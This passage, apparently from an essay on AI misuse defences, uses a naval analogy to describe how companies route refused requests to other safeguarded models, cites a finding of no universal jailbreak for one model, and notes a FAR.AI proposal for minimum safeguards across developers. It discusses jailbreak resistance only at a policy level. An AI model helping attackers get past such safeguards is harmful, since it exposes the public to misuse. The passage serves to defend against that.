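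Companies have some influence over where a blocked user goes, much as a defender can steer a missile toward empty sea. When Fable 5 refuses a request, Anthropic often sends it to an Opus model with its own safeguards, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 either. OpenAI offers a faster, less capable model when extra checks slow down an answer. An honest user still gets some help and has less reason to leave, while an attacker who uses the substitute model stays where the company can see them.

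An attacker who moves to another company's model anyway will face whatever safeguards that company has chosen to build. FAR.AI therefore proposes a minimum standard for all leading models, using only defences that some developers already run. The naval equivalent would have been giving the merchant ships chaff as well.
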